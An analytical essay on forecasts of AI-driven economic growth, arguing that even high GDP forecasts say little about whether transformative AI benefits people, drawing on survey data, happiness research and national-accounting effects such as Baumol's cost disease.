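# Why growth forecasts say little about whether transformative AI goes well

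## What AI growth forecasts claim and what they measure

Economists, banks, research groups and AI companies publish forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic output. These range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to an economy that doubles every year. In debates about AI policy, people often cite the larger figures as a reason to build advanced AI, and to build it soon. To assess that argument, one needs to know what such a large increase in output would imply about whether AI goes well.

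A growth forecast projects the level or growth rate of total output, nearly always real gross domestic product (GDP) or productivity. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a year. Counting only final goods avoids counting flour twice, once as flour and again as part of bread. Statisticians remove price changes to get real GDP, so charging more for the same bread does not count as growth.

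Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity can use either of two measures. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, so it rises when the same people with the same machines and buildings produce more. The same effect of AI gives a different figure on each measure. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compendium by Cunningham (2025), lists an OECD forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or equivalently 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

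The labour share is the fraction of total income that workers receive. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of assets. Welfare means how well people's lives go, and economists usually model it as a function of consumption, leisure, health and length of life. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society, good or bad, is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

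### The range of forecasts

GDP per person in the most technologically advanced countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving. Some AI forecasts give the total growth rate, while others give only the growth that AI adds. A bank's "1.5" may mean 1.5 percentage points on top of that 2 percent, while an AI executive's "15" means 15 percent in total.

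AI's effect on the US economy has been small so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the US data-centre buildout through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the investment goes on imports, which do not add to US GDP. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the total to about 0.6 percent. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, whereas most forecasts concern what an economy can produce once firms use it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, found small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably owed more to causes that predate generative AI.

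The best-known low forecast comes from the 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. Under this theorem, the economy-wide gain from many separate cost savings is roughly the sum of the savings, each weighted by the task's share of the economy. If firms save 10 percent on a task that makes up 1 percent of GDP, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more with the same resources. So a forecaster needs to estimate how much of the economy's work AI will affect and how much it will cut the cost of that work.

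Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula in the same year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two calculations side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
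| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by a factor of ten, although none of their inputs differs by more than a factor of three. Acemoglu summarized his calculation in Fortune (2024), writing that AI will meaningfully affect 4.6 percent of tasks (20 percent times 23 percent) and raise productivity in them by about 14 percent (27 percent times 53.5 percent). Over a decade, this adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu suspects that even his lower number is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Aghion and Bunel also made estimates by historical analogy. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it resembles the electrification of Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8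 points if it resembles the American digital boom around 2000.

Most official and bank forecasts in Cunningham's compendium fall in about this range. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make US GDP 1.5 percent larger by 2035. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years after businesses adopt it widely. A later OECD study estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries such as the United States and Britain. By comparison, labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, as Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) points out, and 1.3 extra points would be worth about $416 billion to the US economy after a single year.

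Forecasts that even very capable AI will add little to growth usually rest on bottlenecks. When production takes many steps and AI makes some of them nearly effortless, the remaining steps limit output. A restaurant with an instant oven, for example, can still serve meals only as fast as its waiters can carry them. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs to production, AI replaces all of it, and total GDP rises by 19 percent over decades. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) disputes a paper in the same tradition by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which such "weak links" limit the gain to about 4 percent by 2040.

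The large forecasts assume that AI and robots can do nearly all work, leaving few bottlenecks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18 percent a year from a model in which full automation takes twenty years. The GATE model, built by the AI research group Epoch AI, projects growth of 30 percent a year by 2035 under its default settings, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that this is not a personal prediction for the United States. Economists sometimes call growth above 30 percent "explosive", and reaching it in GATE requires 50 to 70 percent of tasks to be automated, according to Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* presents a higher estimate, based on data on what each industry buys from the others, that output could double roughly every year if labour were free.

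People at AI companies tend to favour this end of the range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives figures of 30 percent or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) dryly advises anyone choosing a figure, "If you want press coverage, make it a big one."

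### Growth rates and levels

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collect those three predictions in order to dispute them, but they concede a lot. They think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. They also accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth, and they show that a modified textbook model can produce it. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer people to run each one. If machines can do the workers' part too, that limit disappears, and the economy can keep reinvesting its output in more machines, which produce more output.

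For this to happen in practice within ten or fifteen years, they argue, five assumptions all have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that AI has automated. The assumption fails if their money moves to messy jobs that resist automation, to services that people value because a human provides them, or to goods that need scarce physical inputs.
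3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology itself improves explosively, because AI automates research and development.

Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" over that period and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, which would still be about double the recent American rate. They describe the uncertainty as enormous and don't offer this baseline as a ceiling or a forecast. They add that only one of Anthropic's own economic scenarios, which it labels "extreme", reaches double-digit growth.

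Moll has also bet money against explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprints the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two partners win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year, counting from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner. At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20 percent, so someone could take MacAskill's side and still think explosive growth by 2033 is unlikely.

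The growth rates in dispute are hard to interpret because few people can compound them in their heads. An economy that grows at rate *g* for *T* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*T* times its original size. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the country will plausibly be in 15 years, then working out the rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. After 30 years, the country would be four times as rich at the lower rate and a hundred times as rich at the higher one.

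The same calculation makes the other forecasts easier to compare. Growth of 2 percent a year leaves people about a third richer after 15 years. Harford notes that 7 percent, which the investment manager ARK Invest considers plausible, doubles an economy every decade. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent would multiply output by about four to eight in 15 years, and Aschenbrenner's 30 percent would multiply it by about fifty. If faster growth starts later, the rate must be higher to reach the same level. An economy that grows 2 percent a year for the first five years needs about 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by year 15.

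### What experts expect

Individual forecasts reveal little about how opinion is distributed or why it is so divided. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on both. It surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the general public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Respondents received historical data and exact criteria for each question, and the researchers followed up with people whose own answers conflicted. The researchers invited nearly 4,900 experts to get the 121 in the first three groups, so the sample may not be typical, though reweighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little.

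The survey describes three ways that AI might develop by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that reviews literature like a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and writes prize-worthy books, and robots can help in any home or factory. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human, but they don't specify how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate scenario 47 percent and the rapid scenario 14 percent.

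They then forecast the US economy twice over, once with all their uncertainty about AI included and again on the supposition that a given scenario comes true. Across the groups, the median forecast for annual GDP growth up to 2030 was about 2.5 percent. That is barely above the recent average of 2.4, although eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at are lower, at around 2 percent. For 2050 the economists' medians were as follows:

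| | Recent value | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it (labour force participation) | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
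| Average life satisfaction, on a ten-point ladder | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

The changes in the rapid column are large but have precedents. Growth would approach that of the decades after the Second World War, participation would return to levels from before most women joined the workforce, and wealth would be as concentrated as in the late 1930s. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. With one extra point of growth, GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The other groups expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, up to 5.3 percent among the AI experts, but no group's median was close to 30 percent. The economists were much less sure of their growth forecasts in this scenario, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

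The economists added only one percentage point to growth in a scenario where machines outperform people at most tasks, which seems strange at first. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, sorts their written explanations by theme. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. They also expected shortages of power and chips, ageing populations and trade wars to hold growth back. The respondents with the highest forecasts emphasized scientific breakthroughs, and some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant indicator after so much change.

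Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about growth up to 2030 mainly because they expect different growth in the same scenario. The survey team pooled the economists' probability distributions for growth and divided the total variance into four parts. Most of the variance is each economist's own uncertainty, with 78.7 percent from uncertainty about growth within a given scenario and 4.9 percent from uncertainty about which scenario will occur. The rest is disagreement between economists, with 16.1 percent from different growth expectations in the same scenario and 0.3 percent from different views about which scenario is likely. By this measure, disagreement about growth within a scenario is about fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario is likely. This contradicts the claim the team set out to test, Cunningham's conclusion from published forecasts that "The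 disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", by which he meant that people who expect more growth do so because they expect better AI.

The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because their medians for the three scenarios range only from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. Someone who thinks that even extraordinary AI would add only a percentage point to growth has little reason to change a forecast when AI improves. Consistent with this, members of a separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than the survey's respondents did, but forecast much the same economy.

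There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the factor of fifty. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may picture different machines, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them, and it may have missed the AI insiders with the most extreme views. Still, Moll and Imas's dispute with the technologists fits the pattern, since both sides expect very capable AI but disagree about its economic effects. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) likewise suggests that the two camps' starting beliefs divide them more than their beliefs about AI do.

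Acemoglu wanted to know whether task-level evidence supports claims of large macroeconomic effects. Epoch designed GATE to give qualitative insight into how computing power, automation and investment reinforce one another. Karger and colleagues wanted to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about economics, and to see how both bear on policies such as retraining and a basic income. For comparison, they use figures from the US Congressional Budget Office, which projects growth for its long-term budget outlook. The resulting forecasts are all quantities: how much an economy will produce, how soon, and with how many people at work, if AI reaches a certain level and firms adopt it at a certain pace.

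## The argument from growth to a good outcome, step by step

To get from a growth forecast to the conclusion that building advanced AI is a good idea, someone has to add several claims, which people often leave unstated. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will greatly raise output.
2. Higher output per person has gone with better lives.
3. That link will hold under transformative AI.
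4. AI will cause no loss outside output large enough to outweigh the gain.
5. So building AI is desirable.

Growth forecasts are evidence for premise 1 only, so even if the high ones are right, the argument still depends on premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 2 is a historical claim that researchers have argued over for fifty years. Premises 3 and 4 concern an economy that doesn't exist yet, and people who make the argument tend to discuss them only briefly.

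### Who makes the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closest to the bare version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He does explain how the benefits reach people. He argues that technology raises wages, because each worker produces more and employers pay workers according to what they produce, and that it lowers prices, which has the same effect as a pay rise. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value of what they invent, with the rest going to everyone else. On premise 3, he asserts that technology increases the need for human work. On premise 4, he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" and does not estimate the risk.

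The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more careful version of the argument in *The Case for the Longer Term*. Most policies help some people and hurt others, and philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the two. Cowen argues that a large enough rise in wealth avoids this problem, because nearly everyone is better off in a much richer society. Few people would swap life in Denmark today for life in Denmark in 1930. Small differences in growth can produce gaps this large over time. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. After 55.5 years, two extra points of growth a year make a country three times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Cowen also thinks that benefits to future people matter about as much as present ones, which makes the case for growth very strong.

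But Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) recommends maximizing the *sustainable* growth of "Wealth Plus", not GDP. Wealth Plus adds leisure, unpaid work at home and the state of the environment to the usual output figures. The book also holds that absolute human rights limit what anyone may do to pursue this growth. Premise 4 depends heavily on these conditions, and a GDP forecast doesn't show whether any of them will be met. Someone could agree with the whole book, believe a forecast of 15 percent growth, and still not know whether Cowen's rule favours building AI.

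Other defenders argue on statistical grounds that GDP per person is the best general predictor of welfare. They have some evidence for this. The economists Chad Jones and Peter Klenow built a broader welfare measure that includes leisure, inequality and mortality, and its correlation with GDP per person across countries is 0.96.

Dario Amodei's case for AI differs from these arguments, although people sometimes group it with them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes what could happen "if everything goes right" in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. The benefits, such as cured diseases, would be good whatever happened to GDP. Amodei does mention growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries, but calls it a "dream scenario" that would take a great deal of effort, and says that growth confined to rich countries would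 be a terrible moral failure. Amodei also comes close to rejecting premise 3, calling the link from economic development to democracy and peace "a very loose trend" and seeing no strong reason to expect AI to favour either. American policymakers once expected trade to make China freer as it grew richer, but it didn't. In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it reflects a deep worry that governments, companies and the public underestimate what could go wrong.

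### How much better richer people live

Comparing countries at a single point in time gives strong evidence for premise 2. Surveys ask people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *Income and Happiness Across 156 Countries*, by the economist Matt Clancy (2026), compares average national scores for 2010 to 2024 with GDP per person. The fitted line rises from about 4.0 at $1,100 per person to 7.1 at $60,000, and income accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation. Each doubling of income is associated with a score about half a point higher.

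Health follows a similar pattern. Across countries, life expectancy has a correlation of about 0.85 with the logarithm of GDP per person. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, also found that most countries that got richer from 2009 to 2019 gained years of healthy life. The gains were steep in poor countries and slight in rich ones.

Life satisfaction is related to the level of income, and even spectacular growth seems to matter only through how rich people end up. *Economic Growth and Happiness* (Clancy, 2026) compares life satisfaction in 147 countries in 2019 with what their incomes predict. Countries that had grown faster over the previous 15 years were, if anything, slightly less satisfied than predicted, and growth over one or three years made no difference.

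### The Easterlin dispute

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people were happier than poorer people, yet Americans overall had not become happier as their economy grew. In its modern form, the Easterlin paradox holds that richer countries are happier at any given time, but that countries with faster long-run growth do not gain happiness any faster. If that is right, comparing rich and poor countries greatly overstates how much growth will raise happiness in any one country.

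Clancy's data seem to contradict the paradox. On average, satisfaction within a country was higher when income was higher, and the slope was even steeper than the one between countries. But in 60 of the 148 countries with enough data, satisfaction moved in the opposite direction to income, and this was the typical pattern in Africa.

Oparina and colleagues split a similar dataset by income group and held constant five social conditions: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. In low-income countries, growth still went with rising wellbeing. In high-income countries, they found no significant effect over time, with or without these controls. Nobody knows whether the social conditions should be held constant. If growth pays for better health, holding health constant leaves out part of the benefit of growth. But the controls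 are needed if freedom and low corruption raise both growth and wellbeing, because otherwise their effect on wellbeing is attributed to growth.

In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) defends the paradox by objecting to this way of testing it. Happiness drops in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a dataset covering ten or fifteen years will show income and happiness moving together even if neither has a lasting effect on the other. Clancy suggests the same explanation for the steep slope within countries. O'Connor and Easterlin therefore compared long-run trends in up to 123 countries. They treated 13 formerly communist countries separately, because surveys there began after the collapse and recorded mainly the recovery. They found no meaningful relationship between long-run growth and happiness, even in poorer countries. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990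 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell, and India's satisfaction stagnated despite impressive growth. The usual explanation is that people compare their lives with their neighbours' lives and with their own past, and both standards rise with the economy.

Even on the largest estimate, O'Connor writes, an extra percentage point of growth would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. That sounds tiny, but an extra point for a century makes a country only 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and Clancy's comparison between countries predicts a gain of about 0.8 points from that. So the largest long-run estimate is roughly as big as the cross-country relationship that both sides accept. What they dispute is whether the long-run relationship differs from zero at all. Converting the main results to a common unit makes this easier to see:

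| Comparison | Points of life satisfaction per doubling of income |
|---|---|
| Richer and poorer people in the same country (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.3 |
| Richer and poorer countries (Clancy) | 0.5 |
| Richer and poorer countries, with demographics and social conditions held constant (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.2 |
| The same country over time (Clancy) | 0.9 |
| Low-income countries over time (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.6 |
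| High-income countries over time (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.8, or 0.2 with all controls; neither is distinguishable from zero |
| Long-run trends, largest estimate (O'Connor) | 0.7 |

The row for high-income countries matters most for AI because most of the large forecasts concern the United States. Its figures are also the least certain, and Oparina and colleagues stress that they are consistent with a substantial effect in either direction.

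Cowen gives Easterlin a different reply, that the surveys can't settle the matter. Kenyans report more satisfaction with their health than Americans do. Cowen argues that Kenyans have adjusted their answers to what they can reasonably expect, and that people in poor countries do the same when asked about happiness. If so, surveys understate the benefits of wealth. This is plausible, but anyone who accepts it can't use the surveys to support premise 2 and has to rely on measures like life expectancy instead.

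Even there, Easterlin has an alternative "head-start" explanation, in which rich countries are happier and healthier because of policies and knowledge that arrived alongside growth without depending on it. The countries that industrialized first tended to have strong institutions and good education, and they were later the first to adopt worker protections and social safety nets. Sanitation and medicine spread in much the same geographic order. O'Connor also cites research by Mikucka and colleagues in which growth was more likely to go with rising happiness when inequality was stable or falling and social trust did not decline.

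### Taxes and the cost of stagnation

Surveys leave out part of the case for growth. If an economy doubles in size and taxes take the same share of it, the government has twice the revenue. That could pay for pensions in an ageing country or for the safety nets that Easterlin credits with making people happier. Andreessen makes this point about welfare, research and defence, but gives no figures.

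Stagnation also does harm. When total output is fixed, one group can get more only if another gets less, and Andreessen predicts that this leads to infighting and eventually collapse. The manifesto gives no evidence for the collapse, but O'Connor cites studies in which economic losses affect people's happiness more than gains do. Stagnation does the most harm in poor countries. GDP per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and a doubling of income would help a worker in Malawi far more than one in Ohio.

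Even if AI progress were slower, however, people would go on getting richer at the usual 2 percent a year. In a reply to Cowen published alongside the essay, Joshua Kim accepts the power of compounding but asks why we should give up other things to make our grandchildren richer still, if they will be much richer than us anyway. Anyone arguing for building AI *soon* also has to compare that with building it later. If waiting means more people die because cures arrive late, as Andreessen argues, the relevant forecast is about medicine.

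### Whether the link would survive automation

All this evidence comes from economies that could not produce much without people. Firms needed workers, so employers had reason to pay more for an hour of work when it became more productive. Firms also needed customers, most of whom lived on wages. Governments needed taxpayers, which gave ordinary people some leverage over their governments. A correlation that held for two centuries under these conditions can still fail when they change.

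Andreessen argues that technology raises wages because it raises what a worker adds to output. But if a machine can do the worker's whole job, output can rise while the amount a person adds to it falls. Andreessen also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. That is a good reason to expect that people will still have work to sell, but it doesn't guarantee how much they will be paid for it.

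Premises 1 and 3 are in tension because the highest forecasts assume that machines can take over the workers' part, which removes the main historical reason to expect wages to follow output. Someone who expects 3 percent growth because people remain a bottleneck can rely on the historical record much more confidently than someone who expects 30 percent because machines can replace them.

Animals have already lived through a long economic expansion without being workers, customers or taxpayers in this sense. Cowen concedes that growth may not have been good for them, given how much habitat people have taken and how factory farms treat livestock. Farms produce more meat as people get richer, but the animals earn no wages and have no vote. People differ from livestock in many ways, and they start with property, laws and governments of their own, so the example shows only that higher output does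 not automatically help everyone an economy affects.

Extrapolation is also a problem. To predict life in a poor country that becomes middle-income, a forecaster can look at how people live in middle-income countries now. Nobody can do that for an America ten times as rich as today's. Extending Clancy's line that far would put the gain at about 1.8 points, from the current American average of 6.7 to 8.5, but no country in the data is close to that rich. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected extra GDP worth almost 0.2 points on Clancy's line, yet they forecast a small fall in life satisfaction. They may be wrong, but they clearly didn't treat their growth forecast as a forecast of how well people would live.

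### One growth path, two futures

In a hypothetical country, GDP starts at 100 and households consume 70 of it. The population stays the same, and AI raises GDP by 10 percent a year for 15 years, to about 420.

In one version of this future, households still consume 70 percent of output, or about 290, and share it roughly as they do today. Most people work less. Taxes on the owners of AI pay for health care and a decent income for those without jobs, new treatments help people live longer, and voters can still vote out a government they dislike.

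In the other scenario, most output consists of chips, power stations, robots and weapons, which companies and the state buy to produce more of the same. Households consume 15 percent of output, or 63, less than at the start, and a small group of owners gets most of that. The government no longer depends on taxes from ordinary people and has stopped holding real elections. GDP grows at the same rate each year as in the first scenario.

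A forecaster who predicted 10 percent growth would be right about both countries. "Growth is good, other things equal" is still true, because people in either country would probably prefer a bit more output if nothing else changed. Let welfare be *W*(*Y*, *X*), where *Y* is output and *X* is everything else that affects people's lives, including who gets the output, how safe they are, and who governs them. The claim is that raising *Y* while *X* stays fixed raises *W*. A growth forecast predicts *Y*, but AI also changes *X*, possibly by a lot, and the forecast doesn't include those changes.

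"A growth forecast shows that the outcome is good" is a claim about evidence, and there is a standard way to test it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a good outcome after learning the forecast are

odds before × P(forecast | good outcome) / P(forecast | bad outcome).

If the forecast is equally likely in both futures, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however high the growth rate. A forecast of high growth can still count against some bad futures, such as one where constant cyberattacks wreck production and keep growth low, but it doesn't help rule out bad futures with high output. The second country may be far-fetched, as a defender of the argument might say, but the reasons for thinking so would have to come from facts about ownership, taxation and political power.

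### What to check, and in what order

Someone assessing a growth-based case for AI can work through the premises with five checks:

1. **What does the figure count?** Establish whether it refers to total GDP, GDP per person or productivity, what it assumes about AI, and which benefits and harms it leaves out. Until this is clear, there is no definite gain to assess.
2. **Who receives the extra output?** Look for a forecast of what the typical household will earn and consume. The historical evidence concerns countries where a large part of the gains reached ordinary people.
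3. **How likely is a catastrophe?** Growth forecasts usually describe what happens if none occurs. Set the gain to people who survive against the chance that they don't.
4. **Can people still change course?** A generous distribution in the first year is worth less if those who depend on it have no way to defend it in the tenth.
5. **What do direct forecasts predict?** Compare expected health, length of life, life satisfaction and freedom under the proposed course with what people could expect if AI arrived later or under different rules.

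## Checking what the output figure counts and misses

A growth figure can be correct by the rules of national accounting and still be a poor guide to how much people have gained, even in a country that shares its income equally and faces no danger from AI. The figure may be far too low because AI has made something so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, or too high because much of the extra output goes into competing with rivals or repairing damage.

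### How statisticians add up growth

Nobody can add haircuts to cars directly. Statisticians instead measure how fast the quantity of each product is growing and take an average, in which each product counts in proportion to its share of spending. If *s* is a product's share and *g* is the growth in its quantity, then

real GDP growth ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

People's spending habits change, so statisticians keep updating the shares and link the yearly growth rates into a chain. Spending is a sensible weight for small changes, because a price roughly reflects how much buyers value one more unit. It reflects much less of how much they value what they already have, as with water, which is cheap though nobody could live without it.

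Suppose the quantity of automated goods grows by 50 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. If people spend 20 percent of their money on automated goods, the economy grows by 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 1 = 10.8 percent. Once that share falls to 2 percent, the economy grows by 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or about 2 percent, even though the machines are as productive as before and their output still grows by 50 percent a year.

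For automated goods' share of spending to fall, their prices have to drop faster than their quantities rise. If the quantity grows 50 percent a year and prices fall 40 percent a year relative to everything else, spending on automated goods shrinks by about a tenth a year relative to other spending (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). The share then takes about 22 years to go from 20 percent to 2 percent. By then, people have about 7,500 times as many automated goods as at the start.

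The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. A string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more. Orchestras have to raise pay anyway, or their musicians will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same happens to nursing and teaching. As people keep buying these services, a growing share of spending goes to the parts of the economy that improve slowly, and overall growth slows towards their rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and many of the forecasts in which bottlenecks limit growth rely on it.

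The 2 percent in the example is correct. Someone who already has 7,500 times as many automated goods as before may hardly notice getting 50 percent more, and the small weight reflects that. But it would be wrong to conclude from the 2 percent that automation had done little for people, because most of the benefit came earlier.

AI services are already an extreme case of falling prices. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4 times. Meanwhile, the price of AI answers of a given quality fell by 94 percent, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much. Multiplying these increases gives roughly 39 times as much output in a single year. After subtracting inputs such as electricity and adding the value of new models, they put the sector's contribution to the economy in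 2025 at $251 billion. In 2023 dollars, that contribution comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy. Nobody would have bought anything like that much AI at 2023 prices, so neither figure alone measures how much people gained.

Korinek and McKelvey measure AI quality by benchmark scores, though they acknowledge that a model can be less useful than its score suggests. They don't claim that official statistics are missing trillions of dollars, because businesses use much of this AI to make other things, and it reaches GDP only through those products. If every quality improvement had passed straight into final products, AI would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, which they treat as an upper bound. Economists also complained that statistics missed growth from the internet, but the missing growth they found was too small to explain the productivity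 slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different because it may replace workers, whereas people's limited time restricted how useful earlier digital technology could be. If AI starts to compete with human wages instead of with last year's AI, its price may stop collapsing, and growth that had been nearly invisible could show up quite suddenly.

### New goods after full automation

Baumol's explanation assumes that there is some work machines can't speed up. But the economist Philip Trammell has shown that measured growth can slow even after machines can do every job, if the same technology also makes new goods possible.

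In Trammell's example, the population is fixed and everyone's utility is ln(*x*₁) + *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of two goods that a person consumes. Each doubling of good 1 adds the same amount of utility, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each extra unit of good 2 adds as much as the one before. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2 percent a year.

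In year 0, each person has one unit of good 1, and a new technology automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, until each person can have 67 units. People choose 1 unit of good 1 and 66 of good 2, because they value another unit of good 2 more than a second unit of good 1. After year 14, productivity in good 1 doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stops improving. The price of good 1 halves each time its quantity doubles, so good 1 stays at one 67th of spending, and GDP grows by 100/67, or 1.5 percent, a year.

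| | GDP growth if good 2 never exists | GDP growth with good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | 1.5% |

People are much better off with good 2. By year 14 their utility is 66, compared with ln(67), or about 4.2, if good 2 had never existed. After that, their utility rises by about 0.7 a year in both cases, because good 1 doubles each year in both. That gain counts as 100 percent growth in the economy without good 2 and 1.5 percent in the economy with it.

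A critic replied that this result comes from the shape of the utility function and has little to do with automation or new goods. If people could have made even a little of good 2 beforehand, growing productivity would eventually have shifted their spending towards it anyway. On this view, the past is still a reasonable guide, since nothing about AI makes such a shift especially likely.

Trammell agreed that the mechanism is basically Baumol's but thought the difference mattered. People who doubt that Baumol effects will restrain AI growth usually point out that there seems to be no important good that only humans can provide, but this example doesn't depend on such a good. Trammell also thought the timing might not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates old goods also lets people invent new ones.

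Another reader suggested that the slowdown would not happen if machines could make the new goods as easily as the old ones, because productivity in good 2 would then keep rising. Trammell answered with a second example, in which output growth accelerates for every good but GDP still grows at a steady, possibly slow rate.

Neither example is a forecast of slow growth. Trammell would be surprised if this effect outweighed the direct boost from automation, and it could add to that boost if the new goods improve faster than average. But the effect weakens the case for using growth as a proxy for how disruptive or dangerous AI will be, or how good a future it could bring, which is what some of the people who commission growth forecasts want to know. Trammell once argued that growth was closely tied to these questions, but now thinks the link is much looser.

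### Gains that barely register

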